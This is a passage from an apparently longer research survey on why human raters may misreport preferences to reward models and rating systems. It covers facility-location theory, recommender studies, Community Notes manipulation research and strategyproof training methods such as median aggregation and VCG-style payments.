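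If the two raters at 0 expect her to report 9, they could retaliate by each reporting −4.5 to bring the mean back to 0. But those reports are so far from hers that the best clustering again puts her with the other group. The models end up at −4.5 and 17.25, and all six raters are further from their models than if everyone had been honest.

### What facility-location theory adds

Researchers have studied this kind of problem as facility location. An authority asks people where they live, then places a few libraries or schools to keep the total distance people travel small. Each person wants a facility nearby and may lie about her address. The approximation ratio of a placement rule is the total distance it produces divided by the smallest possible total, in the worst case.

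Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Strategyproof Facility Location in Perturbation Stable Instances*, summarise the main results on placing facilities for people who live along a line. With one facility, the median minimises total distance, and even a group acting together cannot gain by lying. With two, a strategyproof rule without randomness can guarantee, at best, a total distance within $n-2$ times the minimum, where $n$ is the number of people. With three or more, no such rule that treats everyone alike can guarantee a total distance within any bounded multiple of the minimum.

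The rule that achieves $n-2$ places one facility at the leftmost reported address and the other at the rightmost. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed it, according to the survey *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021). For the six raters, it places models at 0 and 20, the best possible placement. But suppose one person lives at 0, 98 live at 1 and one lives at 1,000. The rule places the facilities at 0 and 1,000, so the total distance travelled is 98. Moving the facility at 0 to 1 would reduce the total to 1.

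*On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games* (2012) proved that this is the only rule for two facilities on a line that is strategyproof, treats everyone alike, uses no randomness and has a bounded ratio. Lu, Luo and Zhang (2024), in *Design and Characterization of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Game on a Line*, found three new classes of strategyproof rules. They also found that a prediction of good locations can't effectively improve the performance of such rules.

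In more general spaces, no strategyproof rule without randomness has a bounded ratio, even for two facilities. This matters for reward models, which differ in many more ways than a preferred level of detail. The survey reports a randomised strategyproof rule for two facilities with a ratio of 4 in any space, but developers might hesitate to choose their users' models partly at random.

*Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. In its setting, the facilities must come from a fixed list of places, and a person may need only one particular facility. The best ratio without randomness on a line is 7, however many people there are. The paper also corrects an earlier claim of a ratio of 3 in a special case, because people could manipulate the rule behind that claim.

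All these ratios describe the worst case. Fotakis and Patsilinakos asked whether cluster medians are safe from misreporting when people live in clearly separate communities. They call a set of addresses $\gamma$-stable if the best clusters stay the same when any neighbouring addresses are brought closer together by a factor of up to $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is at least $2+\sqrt3$, or about 3.7, and every cluster has at least two members, placing a facility at each cluster's median is strategyproof, provided the rule rejects any set of reports where a cluster is wider than the gap to its neighbour or someone forms a cluster alone.

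The six raters satisfy these conditions. The false report of 9 would also pass the check, because it leaves a cluster 9 wide and a gap of 11, but it would not move the median.

Without the ban on single-person clusters, a rater can gain by misreporting even when each model is set to its cluster's median. Suppose there are two models, with three raters at 0 and five others at 20, 21, 25, 25 and 25. The medians are 0 and 25, so the rater at 20 is 5 away from the nearer model. If she reports 1,000, one model moves to 1,000 and the other covers the remaining seven raters, whose median is 21. She is then only 1 away from the nearer model, while the three raters at 0 are 21 away.

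She gains only if she can use the model at 21. In facility location, people go to the facility nearest their true address. A personalised system that assigned her a model based on her labels would instead give her the one at 1,000. Fotakis and Patsilinakos mention a similar safeguard, which makes a person use the facility placed at her reported address. But this protection would fail if she could open a second account and label honestly there.

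They argue that clear clusters are realistic for schools and libraries, because communities are already well formed and public records can expose a large lie about an address. No public record shows a rater's type, and a developer who infers it only from her labels has nothing else to check them against.

### Misreporting to steer one's own model

A rater may also misreport to get a better model for herself. In a mixture model, a single label can change her most likely type, so a low-income student who wants Pell Grant advice in future would have a reason to choose a response about the grant even if it was badly written.

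A rater may also have reason to misreport because her model is too simple to describe her preferences. Suppose it has a single weight for answer length, but she likes long answers about medicine and short ones about cooking. Honest labels on both topics give her a middling weight. If she mostly asks about medicine, she will be happier with the model's answers overall if she falsely reports that she prefers long answers about cooking too.

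Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) analyse this incentive for video platforms in *Recommending to Strategic Users*. The platform commits to a rule for turning a user's viewing record into recommendations. It then shows her a mixture of videos, records which ones she watches, and uses that record to recommend one type of video. She knows the rule and chooses what to watch to maximise her total enjoyment of the initial videos and the recommended ones. The platform also wants her to enjoy the videos, but it assumes that people simply watch what they like. Haupt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some users will not simply watch what they like if they care enough about future recommendations.

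In their main example, a majority and a minority both like mainstream videos, and each group also likes its own type of video, which the other dislikes. Suppose the minority makes up 45% of users and likes 90% of mainstream videos and 90% of its own type. Suppose also that later recommendations matter twice as much as the trial period. The platform recommends minority videos to anyone who watched one or who watched nothing, and majority videos to everyone else.

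A minority user who watches the mainstream videos she likes gains 0.3 on average during the trial. But there is a 19% chance that she will watch at least one of them and no minority video. The platform would then classify her as a majority user, and she would lose 1.8. Her expected loss of 0.35 is larger than the 0.3 gain, so she does better by skipping all the mainstream videos, even those she would enjoy. Majority users have almost nothing to gain by changing what they watch.

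The minority therefore appears more different from the majority than it is. If all its members watched what they liked, the platform would learn that both groups enjoy mainstream videos and could recommend those to anyone it was unsure about. A minority user's total enjoyment would rise from 2.1 to 2.4, and the majority would gain too. One user can't achieve this alone, because the platform learns from the whole group. Haupt and colleagues prove more generally that, with two types of user, a user is never worse off if the others of her type stop distorting their behaviour.

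In their version of the example, minority users also watch videos of their own type that they do not enjoy. With these numbers they would gain nothing by doing so, because skipping the other types is already enough, but some real users report something similar. Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American users of TikTok, a short-video platform, and about 60% said they took steps to influence their future recommendations. One respondent watched videos from the "correct" categories to the end even when they weren't interesting. About 30% said they would watch different things if the platform offered a private mode. The respondents were older than typical TikTok users, so the percentages may not apply to all its users.

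One remedy Haupt and colleagues propose is to promise users that watching mainstream videos will not affect their recommendations. This removes the reason to skip those videos, but it leaves the platform with less information. They also argue that platforms can treat explicit feedback such as likes as truthful, because a user doesn't have to give up anything enjoyable to provide it. But giving a false like or a false preference label doesn't require giving anything up either.

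### The music-player experiment

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change their feedback to suit an algorithm. They recruited 750 participants and analysed data from 657. Each participant used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose the songs at random, so any differences in behaviour came from what participants believed about the algorithm.

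Cen and colleagues told a random half of the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the purpose of the study was to learn what people in general like. Before the second session, they also told a random third of participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. The remaining third received no such information.

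Participants who believed that likes and dislikes mattered used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time mattered. (The paper reports a ratio of 1.9, although these averages give 1.8.) The first group used about three more likes and dislikes than participants who received no information, and the second group used about three fewer.

The promise of personal recommendations also led participants to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip three more songs within the first five seconds, and listen to each song for less time on average. Cen and colleagues suggest that these participants gave up some enjoyment to provide the algorithm with more feedback.

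Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues respond that the promise of recommendations increased clicks on controls that the instructions never mentioned. It is harder to explain why information about the algorithm had much the same effect with or without the promise. People who used likes only to improve their own recommendations should have responded more strongly to that information when they expected to receive recommendations. Perhaps participants were following habits from other platforms, or wanted the algorithm to understand them.

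The experiment also did not measure whether any likes were false. Someone who likes twice as many songs may only be expressing opinions she would otherwise have kept to herself. The evidence of insincere feedback comes from a survey afterwards, which asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% clearly described acting strategically on the platforms they use, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied considerably across ten runs, so 47% is a rough estimate.

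Some of these participants were trying to help the algorithm. One hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up because "I love punk music". Others hid their tastes by withholding likes from songs they enjoyed, so that similar songs would not fill their feeds. One deliberately reversed ratings on YouTube, liking unappealing videos and disliking appealing ones, to stay unpredictable. Some kept several accounts.

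Strategic feedback is therefore not always deceptive. The thumbs-up for the Blink-182 song misreported the listener's opinion of that song, but gave the algorithm more accurate information about their taste in general. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives a theoretical example in which a user likes some items in each of two categories but clicks only on the ones she likes in one category, so that the platform will recommend from it. Both she and the platform do better than if she had clicked on everything she liked.

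A rating that improves one listener's model can still make a shared model less accurate. If a developer used the same thumbs-up to learn what punk fans think of that song, it would be misleading evidence. The listener has no reason to worry about this, because the error affects other people.

### Users of personalised chatbots

It is less clear whether people do the same with chatbots. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Many users complained that the chatbot flattered them. Some pretended to be a different person to test whether its praise was sincere, and others gave it a less agreeable persona. These users adapted their behaviour to a system that adapts to its users, though mostly to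 get honest answers. The study does not estimate how many people did this.

Other users try to control what a chatbot knows about them. ChatGPT's memory feature stores details about a user for later conversations, either at the user's explicit request or from the system's own inferences (*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 2026). In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions described closing, redirecting or restarting conversations, and one wanted a way to mark memories as outdated or wrong. Participants in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), who built their own support chatbots, wanted to delete some remembered conversations or block them temporarily. The last two studies were small. Wanting to remove a memory is also different from giving a false one, and may have more to do with privacy or a change of mood.

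Steering a chatbot through its memory may be difficult. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that fewer than 5% came from direct user commands. The system extracted the rest from ordinary conversation, so a user often can't tell which remark will affect later answers. Users also have less reason to send indirect signals to a chatbot than to a video feed, because they can ask the chatbot for shorter answers or less praise, and a video feed usually doesn't allow such requests.

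None of these studies measured whether people give false preference labels to improve a personalised model. Some researchers doubt that many would. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) expects most users of recommendation systems to choose whatever they like best at the time. But it warns that people may answer direct questions about their preferences inaccurately to influence their own recommendations or other people's.

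## What happens when raters' inferred viewpoints decide the outcome?

Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system of the social network X, infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings and uses it to decide which notes everyone else sees. Volunteers write short notes that add context to potentially misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system's model resembles the reward models that give each rater a latent vector, although it isn't used to train a chatbot. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outside researchers can test how well the system resists misreporting.

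Meta (2025) initially built its own version, for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, on X's open-source algorithm.

### Separating viewpoint from quality

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the system. A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The model predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives to note $n$ as

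$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, and $i_n$ is the note's quality. The positions of the rater and the note on a single scale are $f_u$ and $f_n$. If the two positions have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. Training fits all these numbers together to minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. X shows a note to the public if its quality exceeds about 0.40 and it passes some further checks, one of which requires $f_n$ to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

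Nobody tells the model what the positions mean. It finds whichever scale best explains who agrees with whom, and on X that usually corresponds to political orientation. It could be something else. An expert consulted for the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) pointed out that if a country's raters divided over a football star, the model would learn that division instead. (The Board is a body that reviews Meta's content policies.)

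To see what the last term does, suppose the overall mean and every rater's leniency are both 0.17, which is typical of X. A helpful rating then leaves 1 − 0.34 = 0.66 to be explained by the note's quality and position, and an unhelpful one leaves −0.34. With the raters' numbers held fixed, scoring a note means fitting a straight line to its ratings, with each rater's position on the horizontal axis and the leftover rating on the vertical axis. The line's slope is the note's position, and its height where the rater's position is zero is the note's quality.

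Suppose half the raters are at −0.5 and half at 0.5. The table ignores the penalty on large values.

| Ratings | Share helpful | Note's position | Note's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 helpful from each side | 100% | 0 | 0.66 |
| 10 helpful from 0.5, 10 unhelpful from −0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0.16 |
| 90 helpful from 0.5, 10 unhelpful from −0.5 | 90% | 1 | 0.16 |

In the last row, 80 more people from the side that already liked the note have voted for it. A simple vote would now show 90% support. The model's estimate of the note's quality doesn't change, because the line already passed through 0.66 at that position. The model counts the extra support as the effect of shared viewpoint.

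Without the ten opponents' votes, many lines would fit equally well, and the penalty would determine which one the model selects. X penalises a large quality five times as heavily as a large position, so the model would still attribute much of the support to viewpoint. With these numbers, a note rated only by people at 0.5 can't reach a quality of 0.30, however many of them find it helpful.

Meta therefore has good reason to claim that rating notes as helpful in large numbers is less likely to work when notes need support from people with different views. But the requirement also gives opponents a lot of power. Ten people blocked a note that ninety supported, much as a small group can block a response when a developer ranks responses by a low quantile. The ten may sincerely find the note unhelpful, or they may rate it unhelpful because it embarrasses their side.

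### Accounts that only appear to disagree

The model infers a rater's position only from her ratings. Meta told the Oversight Board that its system works the same way and ignores likes, follows and reposts. A rater can therefore acquire a false position by rating notes as someone with different views would.

In the example, 80 extra ratings from the supporting side had no effect on the contested note. If 20 helpful ratings came instead from accounts that the model had placed at −0.5, the note's quality would rise from 0.16 to 0.49, because the model would count those ratings as support from the opposing side.

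Selvam and colleagues examined how far coordinated accounts could exploit this on X. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the first author is a former intern there. They ran everything in simulation, using X's public data up to January 2025, which contained 127 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. Their simulated accounts obtained positions from −0.4 to 0.4, a range wide enough to look like a varied group of people.

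They then took notes less than two weeks old, since X locks a note's status after that, and estimated how many extra ratings would lift each one over the threshold. The table gives the share of notes that would need fewer than ten. The middle column uses the positions the simulated accounts reached, and the last column uses a wider range found among real raters.

| Notes with a quality below | Positions from −0.4 to 0.4 | Positions from −1 to 1 |
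|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (X's "not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the threshold for display) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's 7.0% figure is a better guide to what the simulated accounts could have done than its headline figure, 10.7% of notes in the lower half. In both cases, notes that raters clearly disliked could not be raised to the display threshold of 0.40, and the notes most at risk already scored fairly well. A note that scores below 0.40 isn't necessarily misleading, so some of these manipulations would have displayed a good note. The same method could also push displayed notes below the threshold, often with a handful of ratings.

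These figures describe the core model alone. They may overstate the number of ratings needed, because Selvam and colleagues added the most effective rating at each step and did not search every combination. However, the figures do not account for other people's responses. A displayed note attracts more ratings, which may soon remove a poor one from display.

### When "not helpful" raises a score

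Selvam and colleagues also found that an unhelpful rating can increase a note's quality score, because the score comes from fitting a line to the ratings. Suppose everyone who has rated a note is close to −0.5 and found it helpful, and then a rater at −1 calls it unhelpful. The best-fitting line now rises steeply from left to right, so it is higher at position zero than before, which raises the score. The model therefore predicts that the note appeals less to people further from the centre on that side and more to everyone else, even though no one from the centre or the other side has rated it.

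This happens only when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side. Selvam and colleagues call it arguably undesirable. It also means a sincere critic can help publish a note she dislikes, and she can't tell from the model that she has done so.

### What X changed

Selvam and colleagues estimated that manipulating one note's score would cost about $30, nearly all of it for maintaining accounts. Stricter identity checks or a higher threshold would raise that cost, but the checks would exclude some legitimate volunteers and the threshold would delay good notes, which matters because misleading posts spread quickly.

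X's remedy limits the influence of contributors who choose which notes to rate. Contributors rate some notes they come across and others that X asks them to rate. X now calculates a second quality score from the ratings it requested, and withholds a note if this score differs too much from the first. Coordinated accounts can still rate any note, but they can't count on being asked about a particular one. If X requested ratings from 1% of contributors, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to supply the same number of requested ratings as it would if X asked everyone. This estimate comes from a model, not from a measured drop in manipulation.

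X already had other safeguards. It looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both work better against a group that reuses its accounts on many notes. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale, but this does little against a group whose accounts are already spread across the scale.

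Meta told the Oversight Board that it had not detected any coordinated gaming of its system. This is weak evidence that there was no gaming, since a successful group would look like independent people who usually disagree. The Board was not convinced that Meta's safeguards were adequate, and recommended that Meta initially keep Community Notes out of countries with a history of large disinformation networks.

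### Dishonest raters who become the consensus

A few well-placed accounts can manipulate a single note. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked how many dishonest raters it would take to disable the whole system. They ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. They had set each note's true quality, so they could check the algorithm's decisions against it.

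The "bad raters" judged poor notes honestly but reversed their ratings of notes good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the system published only poor notes.

X's algorithm has a filter that should prevent this by removing raters whose ratings match the system's own decisions less than two thirds of the time. The filter catches most bad raters when they are rare, but once they make up more than about 12% of raters, they shift the decisions that the filter uses to judge them.

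A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose 40% of notes are good, and ignore random error and undecided notes.

| Decisions about good notes | Honest rater's agreement | Bad rater's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 60% |
| Half wrong | 80% | 80% |
| All wrong | 60% | 100% |

When the decisions are correct, the bad rater falls below two thirds and the filter removes her. When half the good notes get the wrong decision, both raters pass. When all the good notes get the wrong decision, the filter removes the honest rater and keeps the bad one.

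A second group of bad raters reversed their ratings only for good notes on one side of the scale. Suppressing all of those notes took about 20% of raters and left notes on the other side almost unaffected. The system published about 1% of the targeted notes, down from about 20%. The share of bad raters needed was as low as 5% when raters were more polarised or favoured notes from one side when choosing what to rate. Even when the filter caught many of these coordinated raters, most of the people it removed were honest.

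The system also made many mistakes even without any bad raters. It failed to publish over 40% of good notes in most of the conditions that Truong and colleagues tried, and over 80% when raters varied widely in leniency. Sparse data may explain much of this. In a smaller test where all 2,000 raters judged all 2,000 notes, the system missed only 1.3% of good notes.

Twelve per cent of raters was about 1,300 in the simulation, but would be nearly 140,000 of the 1.15 million raters in X's data from June 2025. Organising that many would be a much larger undertaking than pushing one note over the threshold, although a campaign could target a language or country with few raters.

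The simulated raters also differed from real ones. The bad raters could usually tell a good note from a poor one, which real saboteurs might find harder. Each rater's bias was a single number, as the algorithm assumes, which probably made the algorithm's task easier than it is in practice. Truong and colleagues modelled the publication decision with the two thresholds and the filter, but left out X's detection of correlated raters, its checks on the most active raters, and the later comparison with solicited ratings. Their results therefore show where the core method fails, and the production system may withstand more.

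### Giving better raters more weight

The filter either keeps a rater or removes her. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose a gradual version. Their model multiplies the note's quality by a number $\rho_u$ for each rater:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+\rho_u i_n+f_u f_n.$$

The standard model sets $\rho_u$ to 1 for every rater. The new model gives a rater a higher $\rho_u$ if her ratings follow the estimated quality of notes after the model subtracts her leniency and viewpoint. Her ratings then count for more.

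They rejected a simpler scheme that would give more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts well. The most predictable raters include people who always support their own side and people who call every note helpful. On X's data, that scheme gave the most influence to raters at the extremes. A developer who weights preference labels by each rater's consistency could make the same mistake.

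One test used 45 million real ratings and simulated groups of existing raters marking down good notes from the other side. The new model reduced the resulting squared shift in those notes' scores by 8% to 39%, depending on group size. In a separate test, simulated raters who voted at random, along party lines or always "helpful" received about half the normal weight on average. The coordinated groups were harder to stop because their members had already earned a reputation from at least 50 earlier ratings each, most of them presumably sincere.

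Goyal and colleagues do not claim the method is strategyproof, and they warn that any reputation score gives people a reason to manipulate it. A group could rate carefully for months to build influence, then use it on the few notes it cares about.

New raters pose a different problem. The penalty on large values keeps a new rater's position near zero until she has rated enough notes, so the model treats her as neutral. Neutral raters' opinions affect a note's quality most directly, because the quality is the height of the line at position zero. A system that needs agreement across viewpoints therefore gives considerable influence to people whose viewpoints it hasn't yet estimated. Meta counts helpful ratings only from contributors who have already rated a minimum number of notes.

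### What carries over to reward models

A reward model that infers who a rater is from her labels gives her the same opportunity to appear to be someone else. This matters most when the developer combines the inferred types or positions into one policy and gives special protection to some of them. (Ordinary DPL has no inferred rater position to falsify, although its predicted spread is open to manipulation.)

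Suppose 100 students label responses, 20 with low incomes and 80 with high incomes. To protect the minority, the developer gives the two inferred types equal weight. Ten high-income students don't want the chatbot to mention the Pell Grant. If they answer enough other questions as low-income students would, the model may assign them to the smaller type, where they make up a third of the members. They then reject every response about the grant.

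Even if the 20 real low-income students always choose the grant response, their type prefers it only 67% of the time, which is a lead of 0.7 under the Bradley–Terry model. The high-income type prefers the alternative by 1, so the developer's equally weighted average favours leaving the grant out. Equal weighting was meant to protect the minority, but it let ten raters with only 10% of the population's votes cast a third of the minority's votes.

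Community Notes contributors lose nothing by faking a viewpoint, because everyone sees the same notes. If users of a personalised chatbot did this, they would get responses meant for another kind of person, although that wouldn't deter a hired rater.

Community Notes is also easier to manipulate than most reward models because its contributors choose which notes to rate, whereas contractors usually label the pairs a developer assigns them. X's comparison with solicited ratings makes its system more like contractor labeling. A chatbot that learns from its users' feedback is more like Community Notes, because users write the prompts and decide when to give feedback.

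Paid raters also have less reason to care about the result than volunteers who joined to correct posts they disagree with. The developer knows who they are and can stop hiring them, and they would find it harder to open dozens of accounts. But a labelling project may employ only a few dozen people, and a handful of those would exceed the 12% at which the simulated system collapsed. That threshold was found for one algorithm and can't be applied directly to another.

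X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings, so anyone can calculate where the model places each account. Developers normally keep a reward model's parameters private, so a rater would have to guess how her answers affected her position and couldn't check whether an attempt to change it had worked. However, secrecy doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, and participants in the music-player experiment changed their feedback in response to a brief description of the algorithm. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding weaknesses of the kind that X has now tried to fix.

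A false rating also has a wider effect in a reward model than on X. A note on X has about 70 ratings on average, and a new rating mainly affects that note's score. A preference label affects the scores of many other responses, so a consistent pattern of false labels can influence a whole topic. Thousands of people can see a bad note on X and rate it down, but a user who never hears about the Pell Grant has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

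## Can training methods make honest reporting the best choice?

X's defences make Community Notes harder to manipulate, but a group willing to put in the extra effort can still do it. Some researchers have pursued a more ambitious goal, which is to design training methods under which a rater gains little or nothing by misreporting.

Most of these methods require records of which rater gave which label. A developer can't take the median of several people's preferences without estimating each person's preferences separately, or charge a rater for her influence without knowing which labels are hers. But these records also let a rater gain by answering more consistently than she otherwise would, so the methods rely on information that creates some of the incentives to misreport. The known exception is Wojtowicz and colleagues' result for pooled labels, but it assumes that raters never make random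 errors, which is untrue of real raters.

### Taking the median of raters' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. The method assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it has four steps:

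1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own labels.
2. Surround each estimate with a confidence set, a range that probably contains the weights she reported.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and keep every median that the confidence sets allow.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

Suppose the only feature is the amount of detail, which the policy can set anywhere from −1 (brief) to 1 (detailed). Three raters have weights of −1, 0.5 and 1, and the developer knows the reported weights exactly.

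| First rater's report | Average weight | Policy based on the average | Median weight | Policy based on the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (honest) | 0.17 | Detailed | 0.5 | Detailed |
| −3 | −0.5 | Brief | 0.5 | Detailed |
| 2 | 1.17 | Detailed | 1 | Detailed |

The first rater can reverse the sign of the average by exaggerating, but the median stays at 0.5 whether she reports −3 or −300. She can move the median only by reporting a weight above 0.5, which wouldn't make the policy's responses any shorter. The other two raters already get what they want, so they have no reason to misreport.

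Estimation error brings back some incentive to exaggerate. Suppose each estimate could be off by 0.6 in either direction. The true median could then be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1. Because it could be negative, adding detail might do harm, so the cautious policy sets detail to 0. The second rater would prefer full detail. If she answers as though her weight were 1.5, the lowest possible median rises to 0.4, the policy switches to full detail, and her true reward rises from 0 to 0.5. With four times as many labels, the margins would shrink to about 0.3, and she would get the same result by answering honestly.

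Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, rater $i$ can gain no more by misreporting than a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of raters and $n$ the number of labels from each. The coefficient $\kappa_i$ measures how well her comparisons cover the available policies. It is large if the pairs she judged rarely differed in some feature that a policy could change. Proofs about honest raters usually need the data to cover only the best policy, but a false report could push training towards any policy, so here the data must cover them all. A rater can't influence $\kappa_i$ herself, because it depends on the pairs she sees and not on her answers.

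With 1,000 labels per rater, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.1 for 10 features but rises to 1 for 1,000 features, at which point the guarantee may be too weak to matter. The constant also grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because a rater who almost always makes the same choice reveals little about how strong her preference is.

### What the median costs

If everyone is honest, the average reward per rater falls short of the best possible by an amount of order

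$$\sqrt{\frac dk}+k\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

leaving out logarithms and a coverage factor. The first term is the cost of using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as raters join. The second is the cost of estimation error, and it grows with the number of raters. With 10 features and 100 raters, the first term is 0.32. Reducing the second to the same size would take a million labels from each rater. These are upper limits, and a real policy could lose much less.

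The first term also depends on a doubtful step. The proof treats the median of many raters' weights as close to their average, assuming that extreme weights are rare, but the distribution also has to be roughly symmetric. In the Pell Grant example, the average weight on the advice is 1.2, but the median is −1 however many students take part, so the method leaves the advice out. It resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it also ignores the low-income students' strong preference for the advice.

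Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that a strategyproof method may achieve only about $1/k$ of the best total reward. The median method's loss can still be small because the method assumes that the policies' average features fill a hyperrectangle, a box in which a policy can set each feature to any value in its range regardless of the others. Each feature is then a separate choice between two extremes, which the median settles by majority vote, and nobody gains by lying in a vote between two options.

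The proof of the $1/k$ bound assigns each response its own feature. A policy that gives one response more often must give the others less often, so these features can't vary independently. The box assumption therefore excludes the construction used in the proof.

Without the box, a rater can also gain by exaggerating under a median. In one example, three raters with the weights below compare the responses $a=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $b=(\tfrac34,0)$ from the earlier counterexample. The first rater prefers $b$ and the other two prefer $a$.

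| | First rater | Second rater | Third rater | Median | Reward for *a* | Reward for *b* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (2, 1.2) | (1, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.75 | *a* |
| First rater exaggerates | (2, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (2, 1.2) | (2, 0.6) | 1.30 | 1.50 | *b* |

The first rater doubles her weight on the feature she likes, and her true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Her reward rises because $b$ has more of the first feature only at the expense of the second. Real responses often involve such trade-offs, as when a shorter answer usually leaves something out.

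The guarantee also covers only one rater acting alone. Suppose the box assumption holds for detail and humour. One rater gives detail a weight of 3 and humour −1, a second gives humour 3 and detail −1, and a third gives both −1. If all three report honestly, the median is negative for both features, so the policy is brief and serious. If the first two agree to report that they like both features, the policy becomes detailed and humorous. Each one's reward rises from −2 to 2, while the third rater's falls from 2 to −2. The total rises because trading votes lets the first two express how much they care. A person with several accounts can shift the median without a partner. In the one-feature example, two extra accounts reporting −1 would move it from 0.5 to −1.

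The method requires no payments. It assumes that raters care about the policy itself, which seems the most realistic view of their aims. The evidence for it comes from proofs, not trials with people.

### Voting on each prompt

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a similar result without the box assumption, for a policy that chooses between two responses to each prompt. They still assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features. The developer works out which response each rater would prefer and counts that as the rater's vote. The votes can be combined by majority, weighted majority or lottery, provided that an extra vote never makes a response less likely to be chosen and that a response with every vote is always chosen.

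All such rules are strategyproof. A rater who slightly prefers $b$ has the same single vote as one who would choose it 95% of the time, so she can't gain by answering more consistently. As Wojtowicz and colleagues describe it, any strategyproof method in effect offers each rater a menu of possible policies that depends only on the other raters' reports, and gives her the one she likes best. With a majority vote, she either decides the result for a prompt or can't affect it, so a false vote never helps.

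In the Pell Grant example, the majority would leave the advice out, for an average reward of 0. A lottery that follows a randomly chosen student would include it 20% of the time, for an average of 0.24. Always including it would give an average of 1.2. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the lottery's effect on everyone's average reward as closely as desired, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each student.

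The protection depends on there being only two possible responses, but a chatbot chooses among countless ones. With three, a rater can again gain by lying, as in the five-rater vote. The developer also has to infer each vote from noisy labels, so a rater who is nearly indifferent might exaggerate to make sure her vote is counted for the response she prefers. The four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues used show how much worse off the lottery would leave real people, but not whether they would answer honestly under it.

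### Charging raters for their influence

Economists often deal with misreporting by penalizing it. Park and colleagues ask raters for probabilities instead of a single choice, so a rater might give one answer 60% and another 40%. The system combines the raters' probabilities and trains the policy on answers drawn from the result.

Combining raters' opinions with a simple rule can give raters a reason to lie. For example, one rater gives the first of two answers a probability of 60%, and all the others give it 20%. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gave each answer, 20% and 40%, and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 33% and 67%. If the first rater reports 87% instead of 60%, the lowest probabilities become 20% and 13%, and the combined opinion matches her true 60–40 split.

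To discourage this, Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a payment scheme from auction theory. Write $p_i$ for rater $i$'s true opinion, $P$ for everyone's reported opinions, $A(P)$ for the combined opinion and $d$ for a measure of distance. Her utility is

$$u_i=-d\big(p_i,A(P)\big)-c_i(P),$$

where $c_i$ is the amount she pays. The system chooses the combined opinion with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, and charges her

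$$c_i(P)=\sum_{j\ne i}d\big(P_j,A(P)\big)-\min_q\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,q).$$

This is the extra distance that her report adds for the other raters, compared with the opinion $q$ that would suit them best without her.

Suppose two raters give the first answer a probability of 0.2 and a third gives it 0.8. If we use squared distance to keep the arithmetic simple, the combined opinion is the average of the three probabilities.

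| Third rater's report | Combined opinion | Squared distance from her true opinion | Charge | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.218 | 0.036 | 0.253 |
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.240 |
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.111 | 0.142 | 0.253 |

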